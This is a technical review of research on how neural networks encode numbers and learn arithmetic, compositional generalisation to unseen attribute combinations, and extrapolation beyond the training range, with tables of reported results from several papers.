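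Nguyen trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs modulo 113. It had memorised these pairs after about 500 passes through the data, but it learned to answer new pairs only between passes 9,000 and 14,000, after which it got them all right. No frequency stood out in the embeddings when the numbers were in their usual order, but four did when Nguyen sorted the numbers by their exponents as powers of 3. In this sorted order, 496 of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of their variation at a single frequency, compared with none in the usual order.

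The network therefore seems to add discrete logarithms with the Clock algorithm. In its last step, which *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023) describes for addition, the algorithm scores each candidate answer with a sum of cosine waves that all peak together only at the correct answer. Nguyen found the same sparse pattern for ten primes between 59 and 113, and in about 80% of training runs with different random starting weights. The evidence consists of patterns in the trained networks, and Nguyen reports no experiment that changes the exponents inside a network to see whether the answer changes too.

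An earlier result by Furuta and colleagues fits this explanation. Transformer layers trained on addition helped a new network learn multiplication, and vice versa, but embeddings trained on one operation did not work for the other. We would expect this if both operations use the same computation on numbers arranged in a circle, but in a different order for each operation.

Doshi and colleagues propose, but do not prove, that networks can learn any modular relation of the form h(g₁(x) + g₂(y)), meaning any relation that a suitable recoding turns into a sum. Multiplication qualifies, except for zero, because g₁ and g₂ can be discrete logarithms and h can turn the exponent back into a number. In their experiments, ordinary training did much worse on relations without this form, although a network assembled from separate parts for multiplying and adding could still compute those that training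 failed to find.

These results don't transfer directly to ordinary multiplication. A number's last digit is its remainder modulo 10, and 10 is not prime. Since 2 × 5 leaves the remainder 0, not every digit can have a discrete logarithm. Even modulo a prime, multiplication requires a different ordering of the numbers than addition does, so circles that list the numbers in their natural order suit addition but not multiplication.

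### Four ways to write a number

Kreitner and colleagues compared several encodings by training small transformers of 117 million parameters from scratch:

- *xVal* (2023) represents every number by the same learned vector, multiplied by the number's value. This is a number line, and its developers designed it to be continuous in the value.
- FoNE represents a whole number or decimal by one vector of sines and cosines, with periods that are powers of ten.
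- Digit tokens split a number into separate tokens, either one per digit or one for up to three digits.
- BitTokens, the researchers' own method, puts the 64 bits that computers use to store a decimal number into one vector.

The computer format writes a number as a factor between 1 and 2 times a power of two, so 37 = 1.15625 × 2⁵ and 48 = 1.5 × 2⁵. Multiplying them means adding the exponents and multiplying the factors, which gives 1.734375 × 2¹⁰ = 1776. The format combines a logarithmic part for size with a linear part for exact digits. The network still has to learn to multiply the factors and carry, but it can read the bits without decoding any angles. Multiplying two bits is also simpler than multiplying two decimal digits, since the result is 1 only if both bits are 1.

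The models learned addition, multiplication, division and three kinds of comparison at the same time, along with ordinary text. The numbers had up to 15 significant digits and ranged in size from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The table gives the share of exactly correct answers:

| Encoding | Addition | Multiplication | Division |
|---|---|---|---|
| xVal | 0.2% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| FoNE | 76.7% | 16.4% | 13.6% |
| Up to three digits per token | 92.6% | 29.0% | 37.9% |
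| One digit per token | 96.2% | 78.4% | 51.4% |
| BitTokens | 97.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% |

FoNE does much worse at multiplication than at addition, which matches the prediction for circles. It also did poorly when Kreitner and colleagues trained models on multiplication alone, so learning many tasks at once doesn't fully explain the drop. They measured roughly what share of the significant digits a model got right before its first error. FoNE scored 0.33, single digits 0.96 and BitTokens 0.99.

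Other features of the experiment affect the results in the table. Kreitner and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and the developers of those methods might have obtained better results. The test is particularly hard for xVal, which works with values between −5 and 5, so the researchers had to compress the whole range logarithmically.

The division results are weak evidence about geometry, because BitTokens includes the bits of 1/x with every number x. A model can therefore calculate x/y by multiplying x by 1/y, which it has already received. Without the reciprocal, the division score of a model trained only on division fell from 0.995 to 0.351, well below the 0.773 for single digits.

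Digit tokens give a model more computation per number, because it runs through all its layers again for each token it writes. Models produced about 18 tokens per product with single digits and about 2 with FoNE or BitTokens. The extra passes helped most with the mean of a list of numbers, where single digits scored 0.97, BitTokens 0.53 and FoNE 0.44.

Comparing FoNE with BitTokens is the fairest test of geometry because both use one vector per number and the same network. But BitTokens' success depends on the base as well as on direct access to digits. Its multiplication score fell from 0.99 in base 2 to 0.53 in base 10.

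### Large models with and without written steps

Kreitner and colleagues also gave 500 problems of each kind to eight leading language models of 2025, with instructions not to use a calculator. Some of these models can write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. The table shows exact accuracy for the five models that the researchers tested both with long reasoning and with little or none:

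| Model | Addition, short | Addition, long | Multiplication, short | Multiplication, long | Tokens per product, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% | 8,749 |
| Qwen3 235B | 64.4% | 92.0% | 18.2% | 64.2% | 5,789 |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% | 6,921 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% | 11,901 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.2% | 84.0% | 13.6% | 27.8% | 13,698 |

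Without long reasoning, none of the models exceeded 24% on multiplication. The two Gemini models tokenize numbers one digit at a time, while the others use tokens of up to three digits or similar pieces. Single-digit tokens gave Gemini no clear advantage in the short answers, unlike in the experiment with small models.

Writing out the steps lets a model decode, multiply, carry and re-encode in separate stages, because every intermediate result becomes a new token. The commercial models' results for long reasoning are upper limits, since the researchers couldn't check whether those models used hidden tools. All eight models now have successors, which may need fewer steps.

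*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested models on multiplying 7869 by numbers of different lengths. With the ordinary prompt, a model the paper calls Pro beat one it calls Flash. Flash did better than Pro when it was told to rewrite each number as a polynomial, so that 7869 became 7x³ + 8x² + 6x + 9, and to multiply the polynomials. The powers of x label each digit with its place, which may make it easier for attention to find the right digits. Flash's learned number embeddings stayed the same, so they can't have been the only obstacle.

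### Training as the obstacle

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a small two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers, with one token per digit. After ordinary training, it got about 81% of the individual digits right but less than 1% of the complete answers. A 12-layer model did no better. Ordinary training doesn't always fail this badly, though. They mention earlier work in which a 2-billion-parameter model reached 95% accuracy.

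They attribute the failure to *long-range dependencies*. A digit in the middle of the answer depends on many pairs of digits and on the carries from all lower places. All this information fits into one number, the *running sum*, which is the sum of the digit products for that place plus the carry. In 37 × 48, the running sum for the tens is 52 + 5 = 57, which gives the digit 7 and the next carry, 5. During ordinary training, the model first learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between.

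Either of two changes to the training solved the problem in the same small network. In one version, researchers included the written steps of the calculation in the training examples, then removed a few more of them after each pass through the data. The final model answered without writing out the steps and got every test product right. In the other version, the model never saw written steps but was also trained to predict the running sum at each digit, and it reached 99% accuracy.

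The successful model also represents digits on circles. In its final layer, even digits form one pentagon and odd digits another, as expected from a combination of periods 2 and 5. A six-term formula, made up of a constant and terms for periods 2, 5 and 10, explained 99% of the variation in that layer and 84% in the embeddings. Six terms would explain about 56% of the variation in ten random values, so the fit in the final layer is much more convincing than the fit in the embeddings. The researchers saw no obvious pattern in the model that failed.

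To multiply two digits, this model first adds their vectors in a weighted sum, which attention computes in the first layer. The pair can be recovered from this sum, but no term in it depends on both digits, so later parts of the network have to compute the product from it.

Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, obtained a similar improvement by changing only how they wrote the problems. Their six-layer transformer was also trained on four-digit products without written steps. It got 1% of the products right when the digits were written next to each other and 89% when there was a space between them. Two further runs with spaces, using different random starting weights, reached 80% and 78%. They ran the version without spaces only once.

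They suggest that a space gives the model a separate position to prepare the next digit. After the fourth of the six layers, the hidden states at this position lie on a ring, with the angle giving the incoming carry. After the last layer, they are grouped by the digit to be written instead. When the researchers replaced the hidden state before one of the middle digits with one from another problem, the answer changed to fit the other problem's carry in up to 84% of cases. They matched the problems by the sum of the digit products, so this test doesn't show whether the position stores only the carry or the full running sum. The study also doesn't separate the effect of a free position from that of extra computation, since every space also gives the model more positions to calculate with.

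Once a model has the digit products, the remaining work is mostly addition with remainders, for which circles are well suited. This addition can still be the bottleneck. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a model of about 10.6 million parameters that wrote out its calculations. It got the single-digit products and the zeros right and could add two numbers almost perfectly. But the format required it to add as many as nine partial products in a single step, and it got none of the multi-digit products right.

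### How training shapes the encoding

Training usually produces the encoding, so the choice between the two is partly artificial. In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) trained one simple network on sums and another on products, with one token per number and very small starting weights. Early in training, two numbers had similar embeddings if they led to similar sets of answers.

Suppose the second number runs from 1 to N. Under addition, 7 and 8 share all but one of their N possible answers, so neighbouring numbers have similar embeddings. Under multiplication, 7 and 8 share only one answer in eight, while 3 and 6 share half. The embeddings for addition therefore formed an ordered line. Those for multiplication formed groups such as {1, 2, 4, 8, 16}, {3, 6, 12} and {5, 10, 20}, whose members differ only by factors of two.

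Training on products therefore does leave a multiplicative pattern in the embeddings, but it is neither a circle nor a logarithmic line, on which 7 and 8 would be close together. Yao and colleagues don't test whether these groups help the network multiply new pairs. The pattern also changed later in training, when the line split into odd and even numbers. Fu and colleagues found that for sums short enough to fit into one token, the representation that emerges also depends on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights.

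### Weighing the two explanations

Kreitner and colleagues' own data show that a good encoding is not enough. Their models normally practised on products with few non-zero digits before moving on to harder ones. When the researchers presented the problems without this order, the multiplication scores changed as follows:

| Encoding | Easy problems first | No order |
|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 0.300 | 0.285 |
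| Up to three digits per token | 0.450 | 0.339 |
| One digit per token | 0.893 | 0.484 |
| BitTokens | 0.991 | 0.385 |

BitTokens multiplied almost perfectly when the training problems were ordered, but did worse than single-digit encoding when they were not. Ordering the problems hardly improved FoNE. In this experiment, a model needed both a suitable encoding and suitable training to multiply well. However, the order may have favoured encodings with visible digits, because it ranked problems by their digits.

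The models of Bai and colleagues and of Satariyan and colleagues succeed with circles that represent single digits, so they don't refute the argument against circles. Their input is split into digits, so the models can skip decoding and have separate positions for the intermediate results. FoNE puts all the digits of a number into one vector, and the network has to separate, multiply and recombine them within six layers. There is good evidence that the encoding is an obstacle in this case. For models that read digits one by one, the evidence suggests that the obstacle is training, since the same network went from 1% to 99% accuracy when only the training goal changed.

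A network may still learn a task when its input encoding is unsuitable. Furuta and colleagues found that networks could learn elementary modular arithmetic with frozen random embeddings, so the later layers must have built whatever structure they needed. To test whether later layers can also do this for long products of numbers encoded on circles, one could train a FoNE model to predict the running sums as well as the answer. If it then multiplied as well as BitTokens, FoNE's low score in the original comparison would be mainly a failure of training.

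## Unseen combinations of attributes

The networks that learned to multiply modulo a prime were trained on some pairs of numbers and then tested on pairs they had never seen. A model that has seen blue objects and cubes, but never a blue cube, faces the same problem. Its chances of answering correctly depend on how the two attributes combine to give the answer, and on whether training can change how the model represents them.

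### Completing a two-by-two table

Let f(i, j) be the correct answer when the first attribute has value i and the second has value j. With two values each, the answers form a table of four cells. Suppose we know f(1,1), f(1,2) and f(2,1). If each attribute makes its own separate contribution, changing the first one from 1 to 2 has the same effect whatever the second one is, so

f(2,2) = f(1,2) + f(2,1) − f(1,1).

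This additive completion works for some tables and fails for others:

| Task | f(1,1) | f(1,2) | f(2,1) | Additive prediction | True f(2,2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area of a rectangle with sides 1 or 2 and 1 or 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Base-10 logarithm of the same area | 0 | 0.477 | 0.301 | 0.778 | 0.778 |
| Exclusive or | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Logarithms solve the problem for areas, since 0.778 is the base-10 logarithm of 6. Neither logarithms nor any other choice of numbers solves it for the exclusive or. If g stands for "no" and h for "yes", the prediction is 2h − g. This equals the correct answer, g, only if g = h, which would make "yes" and "no" the same number.

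A classifier has an easier task, because it only needs a positive number for "yes" and a negative one for "no". For the logical "and", the values −3, −1, −1 and 1 have the right signs and are additive. But no additive table has the right signs for the exclusive or, because f(1,1) + f(2,2) equals f(1,2) + f(2,1) in every additive table, and the exclusive or needs the first sum to be negative and the second positive.

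### What a kernel model does with an unseen pair

Nothing in the design of an ordinary neural network forces it to add. Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?*, prove that some networks do so anyway on unseen pairs. Their theorem concerns *kernel models*, which compare a new input x with every training example:

f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + a₂K(x, x₂) + …

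K(x, x₁) is the similarity between x and the first training example, given by the dot product of their feature vectors. Training sets the weights a₁, a₂ and so on, but the features stay fixed. A deep network behaves approximately like this if it is very wide or starts from large weights, because training then hardly changes its features. In narrower networks, or those with small starting weights, training can change the features considerably, which researchers call *feature learning*.

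The theorem assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many attributes they share. A red cube is then as similar to a red sphere as to a blue cube, and no two colours are more alike than any other two. Lippl and Stachenfeld call such inputs *compositionally structured*. They show that if the inputs have this property, so do the features of an infinitely wide network with random weights.

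Let κ₀, κ₁ and κ₂ be the similarity of inputs that share no attributes, one attribute or both. For an unseen pair (i, j), the prediction has three parts:

1. No training example shares both attributes with the pair, so every similarity is either κ₀ or κ₁. Each example therefore contributes at least κ₀ times its weight, and these contributions add up to a constant.
2. Examples with value i for the first attribute contribute an extra κ₁ − κ₀ times their weights. The total depends only on i.
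3. Examples with value j for the second attribute do the same, and the total depends only on j.

The prediction is therefore a constant plus one number for i and one for j. A pair from the training data also gets a term equal to its own weight times κ₂ − 2κ₁ + κ₀. This term lets the model fit any training table, including the exclusive or, but predictions for other pairs don't include it.

In the example with areas, let κ₀ = 0, κ₁ = 1 and κ₂ = 2. Weights of −1.5, 2.25 and 1.75 for the rectangles with areas 1, 3 and 2 reproduce all three known areas. For the first rectangle, 2 × (−1.5) + 2.25 + 1.75 = 1. The missing rectangle shares one side with the second and one with the third, so the model predicts 2.25 + 1.75 = 4.

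With three or more attributes, the model also adds a term for every partial combination it has seen, a property that Lippl and Stachenfeld call *conjunction-wise additivity*. Suppose a cue indicates whether to judge an object by its colour or its shape. The effect of colour then depends on the cue, which is an interaction. But if the model has seen every cue with every colour and every cue with every shape, it can add the terms for these pairs to judge a new combination of colour and shape. The theorem therefore allows interactions only between attribute values that the model has seen together.

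### Mistakes on additive tasks

A kernel model can get an unseen pair wrong even when the right answer is a sum. Suppose κ₂ is 3 instead of 2 in the example with areas, so the features include something unique to each pair. The model still fits the three known areas exactly, but it predicts about 1.86 for the fourth, well below the additive answer of 4. Training has stored part of each answer in the terms for individual pairs, which don't help with a new pair. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a *memorization leak*.

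They calculated its size for a task in which each input stands for a hidden number and the model has to output the sum of two such numbers. The training data contain all pairs in which at least one number comes from a chosen set of p numbers. If the numbers average zero, both in this set and overall, the prediction for an unseen pair is the true sum times

m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S),

where S is the share of the representation devoted to each single number. If the features contain nothing specific to pairs, S is 0.5 and m is 1. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 2/3, so the model predicts 4.67 for 3 + 4. With p = 3, it predicts 6. The formula gives the same factor inside and outside the range of the chosen numbers, though real networks can do worse outside it.

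Models make another kind of mistake in the task with the cue. Suppose colours and shapes each belong to category 1 or 2, and the training data leave out every object with a category 2 colour and a category 1 shape. A model that always guesses category 1 when the cue is "colour" and category 2 when it is "shape" will be right on two thirds of the remaining data, but always wrong on the missing objects. Depending on their features, kernel models got either all of the missing objects right or none of them.

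### Tests on deep networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld then trained deep networks on image versions of both tasks, using convolutional networks (a standard design for images) for handwritten digits and two other kinds of network for small photographs. In the addition task, predictions for unseen pairs were roughly proportional to the true sums but too close to zero, as the formula predicts. The convolutional networks' predictions improved with more training pairs, and also when the digits were farther apart in the image, which made the networks' features less specific to pairs. In the task with the cue, all three kinds of network did better than chance when few combinations were missing, but worse than chance when the whole group described above was missing.

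The researchers measured additivity by fitting a sum of terms for single attributes and familiar combinations to the networks' outputs. In the task with the cue, these sums generally explained over 95% of the variation in the convolutional networks' outputs, but less when the digits were close together.

The features of the convolutional networks changed substantially in training, so these were not kernel models, and the size of the memorization leak didn't match the theory exactly. Additive behaviour therefore extends beyond the case covered by the proof. But both tasks have additive solutions, so a network that had learned the right rule would also look additive. Deep networks made the predicted mistakes in these experiments, but that isn't evidence that they can only add.

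Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, extended the theory to rankings. A model that learns A > B and B > C can infer A > C by giving each item a rank and subtracting one rank from the other. The difference is a sum with one term for each item, so a kernel model can compute it. They then added an exception, such as E > C in a list that otherwise runs from A down to G. No ranking can satisfy C > D, D > E and E > C at once.

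For an unseen pair, the kernel model still outputs the difference in rank. For a training pair, it outputs

m·y + (1 − m) × (difference in rank),

where y is the correct answer, +1 or −1. This m is a different number from the factor above and measures how much the model relies on memorising pairs. If the features contain nothing specific to pairs, m is 0. The model then gives C, D and E the same rank and can't learn the exception. If the features represent only whole pairs, it can learn the exception but can't infer anything about new pairs. In between, it can do both, but learning E > C tends to push E's rank above C's, which can lead to mistakes about items on either side of the loop, such as B and F. Cheng and Lippl report that language models fine-tuned on ordered relations followed the general rule but made systematic mistakes of the kind the theory predicts.

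### When image embeddings have to be sums

Recognising an attribute is a task that suits addition, since whether an object is red doesn't depend on its shape. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, asked what embeddings must look like if simple classifiers are to recognise attributes in unseen combinations. Their proof makes four assumptions:

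- There are k attributes with two values each, and a fixed network gives one embedding for each of the 2ᵏ combinations.
- A linear classifier reads each attribute from the embedding. Training adjusts it by gradient descent, in small steps that reduce the cross-entropy loss, a standard measure of classification error.
- The training set consists either of any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, or of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single attribute. With ten attributes, these are 513 or 11 of the 1,024 combinations.
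- Every permitted training set leads to classifiers that are right about all combinations and assign the same probabilities.

Under these conditions, each embedding is a sum of one vector per attribute, and the offsets for different attributes are *orthogonal* (at right angles). This structure is also sufficient for the classifiers to generalise in the same setting.

With two attributes, both kinds of training set consist of any three cells of the two-by-two table. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary that leaves the widest margin between the two classes. If a red circle is at (0, 0), a blue circle at (2, 0), a red square at (0, 1) and a blue square at (2, 1), the boundary between red and blue is the line x = 1, whichever object is missing. If both squares are moved one unit to the right, the four points still form a parallelogram, so the embeddings are still sums, but the offsets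 for colour and shape are no longer at right angles. The boundary is then x = 1 without the red square and x = 2 without the blue circle, and in both cases the missing object lies exactly on the boundary.

If the squares move only 0.2 units, the classifiers get the colour and shape of every missing object right, but the boundary still depends on which object is missing. Perfect accuracy therefore doesn't require exact right angles. The conclusion that right angles are required also depends on equal probabilities, a condition Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation. Developers usually train the embedding network once, on a single dataset, so the word "requires" in the paper's title holds only under conditions that real models meet approximately at best.

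The researchers then measured how close existing models come to this structure. They tested CLIP and SigLIP, which learn to match images with captions, and DINO, which learns from images alone. For each attribute value, they averaged the embeddings of all images that had it, then used sums of these averages to predict the individual embeddings. They looked only at the directions that linear classifiers use to recognise the attributes, and rescaled them so that no direction dominated. The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variation, compared with 12% to 42% for a random baseline.

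The evidence for right angles is stronger. Directions for different attributes had an average cosine similarity of 0.09 to 0.12, or an angle of about 84°. In a network with random weights, the average was 0.32. Directions for the same attribute had an average similarity of 0.53 to 0.55.

Models whose embeddings were closer to sums also recognised attributes more accurately in unseen combinations. The classifiers were trained on 10% of the combinations. The correlation held on all three image collections in the main comparison. It doesn't show that additive structure causes the higher accuracy, because a better model could have both for other reasons.

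If an additive embedding is u + v, with u for colour and v for shape, a linear output w·(u + v) equals w·u + w·v, which is still a sum of a colour term and a shape term. A linear classifier therefore can't compute an exclusive or of colour and shape from the embedding, but a later non-linear layer could. Sums also lose information about which attributes belong together. A red cube beside a blue sphere has the same sum as a blue cube beside a red sphere, so a purely additive description of a scene could identify the attributes present but not which object has which.

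### Training data that produce sums

Networks don't always learn additive embeddings. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) trained image classifiers from scratch and varied the number of values per attribute, the number of combinations seen for each value and the number of images. Accuracy on unseen combinations improved with more values and more combinations, but not with more images of the same combinations.

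When the data had little variety, the networks relied on accidental regularities in it. With moderate variety, their features distinguished the attributes but were not additive. Additive features appeared only with high variety. A proof in the same paper shows that once the features are additive, two combinations for each value are enough for perfect generalisation. With ten colours and ten shapes, that means 20 of the 100 combinations.

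These results may help explain why existing models are only partly additive. Even LAION-400M, a set of about 400 million captioned images, contains few or no examples of many plausible combinations, such as a "tiny seat". The researchers chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations, so poor generalisation in these experiments is unlikely to result from stopping training at the wrong time.

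### Sums in sentence, user and word embeddings

*Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* applies a similar test to other kinds of data. The sentence data consist of 2,458 requests to a digital assistant, labelled with 90 combinations of 47 concepts, such as location, theatre name and film genre. The researchers averaged the embeddings of all sentences with the same combination, set one combination aside and fitted a vector for each concept to the other 89. They then added the vectors for the concepts in the missing combination and checked whether the combination's averaged embedding was among the five closest to this sum. As a baseline, they repeated the test with shuffled labels.

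| Embedding model | Cosine similarity, true labels | Cosine similarity, shuffled | In top five, true labels | In top five, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 59% | 4% |
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 0.78 | 0.49 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 52% | 5% |

Llama has the highest cosine similarity but the lowest accuracy, because its sentence embeddings are all close together. A high similarity is therefore weak evidence without a baseline. In the same study, a language model with random weights reached a similarity of 0.988, and shuffling the labels barely changed this figure.

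The baseline also matters for the comparison between SBERT's layers:

| Layer | Cosine similarity, true labels | Cosine similarity, shuffled | Difference | In top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.889 | 0.781 | 0.108 | 59% |
| 2 | 0.940 | 0.858 | 0.082 | 61% |
| 4 | 0.941 | 0.830 | 0.111 | 66% |
| 5 | 0.941 | 0.827 | 0.114 | 62% |
| 6 (last) | 0.776 | 0.487 | 0.290 | 59% |

The researchers conclude that additive structure peaks in layer 4 or 5 and drops abruptly in the last layer. The top-five accuracy supports a peak in layer 4, but the evidence for an abrupt drop is weaker. The similarity with shuffled labels falls even further in the last layer, so the true labels have a larger advantage there than in any other layer. The drop may occur because the last layer spreads the sentences out more.

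For the knowledge graph, the researchers used embeddings of film viewers, learned from their ratings with TransE. They averaged the embeddings of viewers with the same gender and age group, which gave 14 combinations. Sums for unseen combinations had a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the true averages and identified the right combination 94% of the time. This test is fairly easy because there are few candidates and TransE itself represents relations by addition.

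Word2vec did much worse. For 278 words made of a root and several suffixes, such as "weightily" from "weight", "-y" and "-ly", the sums had a cosine similarity of only 0.44 to the true embeddings. This was better than with shuffled labels but left much of each embedding unexplained. Roots and suffixes evidently don't act independently; if they did, the attribute model of word co-occurrence would predict exact sums.

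The measurements don't show whether a poor fit comes from an interaction or from incomplete labels. For instance, a theatre's name can reveal its location even if the sentence has no location label. The researchers also mention idioms such as "hot dog", whose meaning isn't the sum of its parts, but the concept labels don't test these.

### How feature learning can escape the limit

The proof for kernel models assumes fixed features, so a network that learns new features might complete tables that aren't additive. Lippl and Stachenfeld tested this with six items in two hidden groups. The network sees two items and must decide whether they belong to the same group. If it has learned that A matches B and that B matches C, it should infer that A matches C. The task is an exclusive or applied to the hidden groups, so a kernel model can't make this inference.

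Small networks with one hidden layer learned the training pairs but failed on new ones when their starting weights were large, as the theorem predicts. When the starting weights were very small, the networks also got the new pairs right. Training from small weights favours solutions with few distinct features, so one unit can respond to several overlapping pairs, such as A with B and B with C. It then responds in the same way to A with C. In the trained networks, each unit had identical weights for items in the same group.

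The network has in effect replaced six items with two groups. The pair A and C is new, but the training data include other pairs drawn from a single group. The network can learn the groups only if the training data contain enough overlapping examples. In the original two-by-two table for the exclusive or, one of the four cells is missing, and the other three do not determine its value, with or without feature learning.

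The transformer that learned multiplication modulo 113 is another strong example, because a model couldn't get every pair right if it scored each possible answer only by adding a score for the first number to a score for the second. Over all pairs of non-zero numbers, such a model's scores for the correct answers have the same total as its scores for double those answers, modulo 113, so the correct answers can't all score higher.

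Networks with small starting weights still made the mistake with the cue. When the whole group of combinations was missing, these networks failed too, and their outputs were perfectly additive. Convolutional networks learned the task with hidden groups from images of digits only to a limited extent. They didn't generalise at all when the digits had no space between them, and improved as the distance increased.

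Lippl and Stachenfeld also took 1,800 existing image models, designed to represent each attribute separately, and trained only a linear output on their features. None generalised systematically on the task with hidden groups. Their features don't satisfy the theorem's assumption about similarity, so the limit seems to hold beyond the cases the proof covers, at least when the features are fixed.

The two sets of results are compatible. The evidence for an additive limit is strongest for fixed features, as in linear probes, and the clearest exceptions come from small networks that learned new features from many overlapping examples. A large pretrained model may or may not have this limit after fine-tuning, depending on how much its features change. Cheng and Lippl found mistakes suggesting that language models can behave much like kernel models, but rankings are additive apart from the exceptions.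 The task with hidden groups would be a clearer test for language models, because a sum can't give the right answers.

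## Values outside the training range

A number larger than any in the training data has no familiar parts, at least if the model represents it as a single quantity, whereas a new combination such as a blue cube may have a color and a shape that both appeared in training. The prediction for the number then depends on how the network extends the curve it has fitted, and the most common type of network extends it in a straight line.

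### Straight lines beyond the data

A *ReLU network* consists of units that compute a weighted sum of their inputs and replace negative results with 0. Plotted against one input, each unit's output is flat on one side of a bend and sloped on the other. Many such outputs add up to a line with many bends, which can follow a curve closely but is straight beyond the last bend.

The last bend could still lie far beyond the data. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that training usually prevents this. Their theorem covers a two-layer ReLU network that is infinitely wide, starts from random weights and learns by gradient descent in infinitely small steps to reduce the squared error. Like the kernel models in the previous section, such a network keeps its features fixed. Let f be the trained network and v a direction from the origin. As t grows,

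f((t + h)v) − f(tv) → βh

for every h > 0, where the slope β depends on the training data and on v. The gap between the network's actual slope and β shrinks in proportion to 1/t. The researchers also trained ordinary networks of various depths and widths and fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range. The fit was nearly perfect every time (R² above 0.99).

Suppose a network fits y = t² well up to t = 10, where the slope of the curve is 20. If the network's output continues at this slope, it predicts 100 + 20 × 10 = 300 at t = 20, where the true value is 400. At t = 100, it predicts 1,900 instead of 10,000.

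The theorem concerns points far from the origin. For points outside the training data but close to the origin, *A Special Case of Quadratic Extrapolation Under the Neural Tangent Kernel* (Kim, 2025) finds that infinitely wide ReLU networks extrapolate quadratically instead.

In experiments by Xu and colleagues, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, sums of cosines and sums of square roots. They succeeded on linear functions and, with suitable training settings, on the sum of absolute values |x₁| + |x₂| + …, which is straight along every ray from the origin.

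These results depend on whether a relation is linear, not on whether it is additive or multiplicative. The function √x₁ + √x₂ has no interaction, so an additive model can predict every new combination of familiar values, but the network fails on larger values because the square root is curved. Doubling a number is linear, and so is any relation matrix, so the theorem doesn't rule out extrapolating either. The product z = xy is a problem because doubling both factors quadruples the result.

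### Other continuations

Other types of unit produce different errors. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained three networks with 64 units each on y = x² for x between −3 and 3. Beyond x = 3, the ReLU network's predictions kept rising with a slope of roughly 6, the slope at the edge of the training range, which gives about 27 at x = 6 instead of 36. Sigmoid units level off for large positive and negative inputs, so the second network's predictions flattened near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. The third network used GELU units, a smoothed version of ReLU that is common in transformers. It came closest to the true curve between −6 and 6, but a similar GELU network predicted only about 1,100 at x = 200, where the square is 40,000. A test just beyond the training range could therefore have given the false impression that the network had learned to square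 numbers.

Many networks also contain *layer normalisation*, which shifts and rescales each hidden vector to a standard mean and spread. This removes most of the information about the vector's length. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that one layer normalisation step anywhere in an infinitely wide network keeps the network's output, averaged over random starting weights, within a fixed bound for all inputs. The paper also reports experiments with ordinary networks trained on a line, a parabola and a sine wave. Outside the training range, plain ReLU networks continued the trend from the edge of the data, while those with layer normalisation soon levelled off.

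The bound prevents extreme outputs, which could be dangerous in a robot arm, for example. But it also makes the network fail even on y = x when x is far enough outside the training range. Transformers normalise their hidden states in every layer, so the success of plain ReLU networks on linear functions may not carry over to language models.

### Directions the training data must cover

A network may be able to represent a function exactly and still extrapolate it wrongly. Rocha and colleagues give the example of a sawtooth with fifty teeth, which a ReLU network can represent in full. If the training data cover only three teeth, the network has no way to learn where the other bends are.

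A network can make wrong predictions outside its training range even when the true relation is a straight line. Suppose it learns y = x from positive numbers only. A single ReLU unit that outputs x for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones fits these data perfectly, but it predicts 0 at x = −5. Linear regression would avoid this mistake because its slope is the same for all inputs.

Xu and colleagues prove that their infinitely wide network learns a linear function correctly everywhere, given enough data, if the training region is connected and meets every ray from the origin. A cube around the origin satisfies this condition. With d inputs, as few as 2d well-chosen examples are enough, such as (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) for two inputs. In experiments, errors outside the range were small when the training data covered all directions, and much larger when some inputs had only one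 sign or when one input was constant.

In 1998, Gary Marcus proposed a task in which a network receives a whole number from 0 to 31 as five binary digits and has to return the same digits. It trains on even numbers, whose last digit is always 0, and is then tested on odd ones. Mitchell and colleagues first tried a single linear layer. It learned the even numbers almost perfectly but had a squared error of 0.99 on the odd ones, about what it would get by copying the first four digits and always answering 0 for the last. Because the last input was always 0 in training, the weights from that input were never corrected.

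They then found four ways to bring the error on odd numbers below 0.0001:

- *Swap the codes.* If 1 stands for the digit 0 and 0 for the digit 1, the last input is always 1 in training. The layer has no constant term, so it must use this input to produce the last output, and it learns to copy it.
- *Require an orthogonal matrix.* Such a matrix preserves lengths and angles. Once the first four digits go to their own places, the last input can only go to the last output, possibly with a minus sign, which the researchers removed by taking absolute values.
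- *Use convolution.* The network applies the same five weights at every position, so what it learns from the first four digits also applies to the last.
- *Convert the digits to one number.* The network receives 1 × the units digit + 2 × the next digit + 4 × the next, and so on. It then has only one weight to learn.

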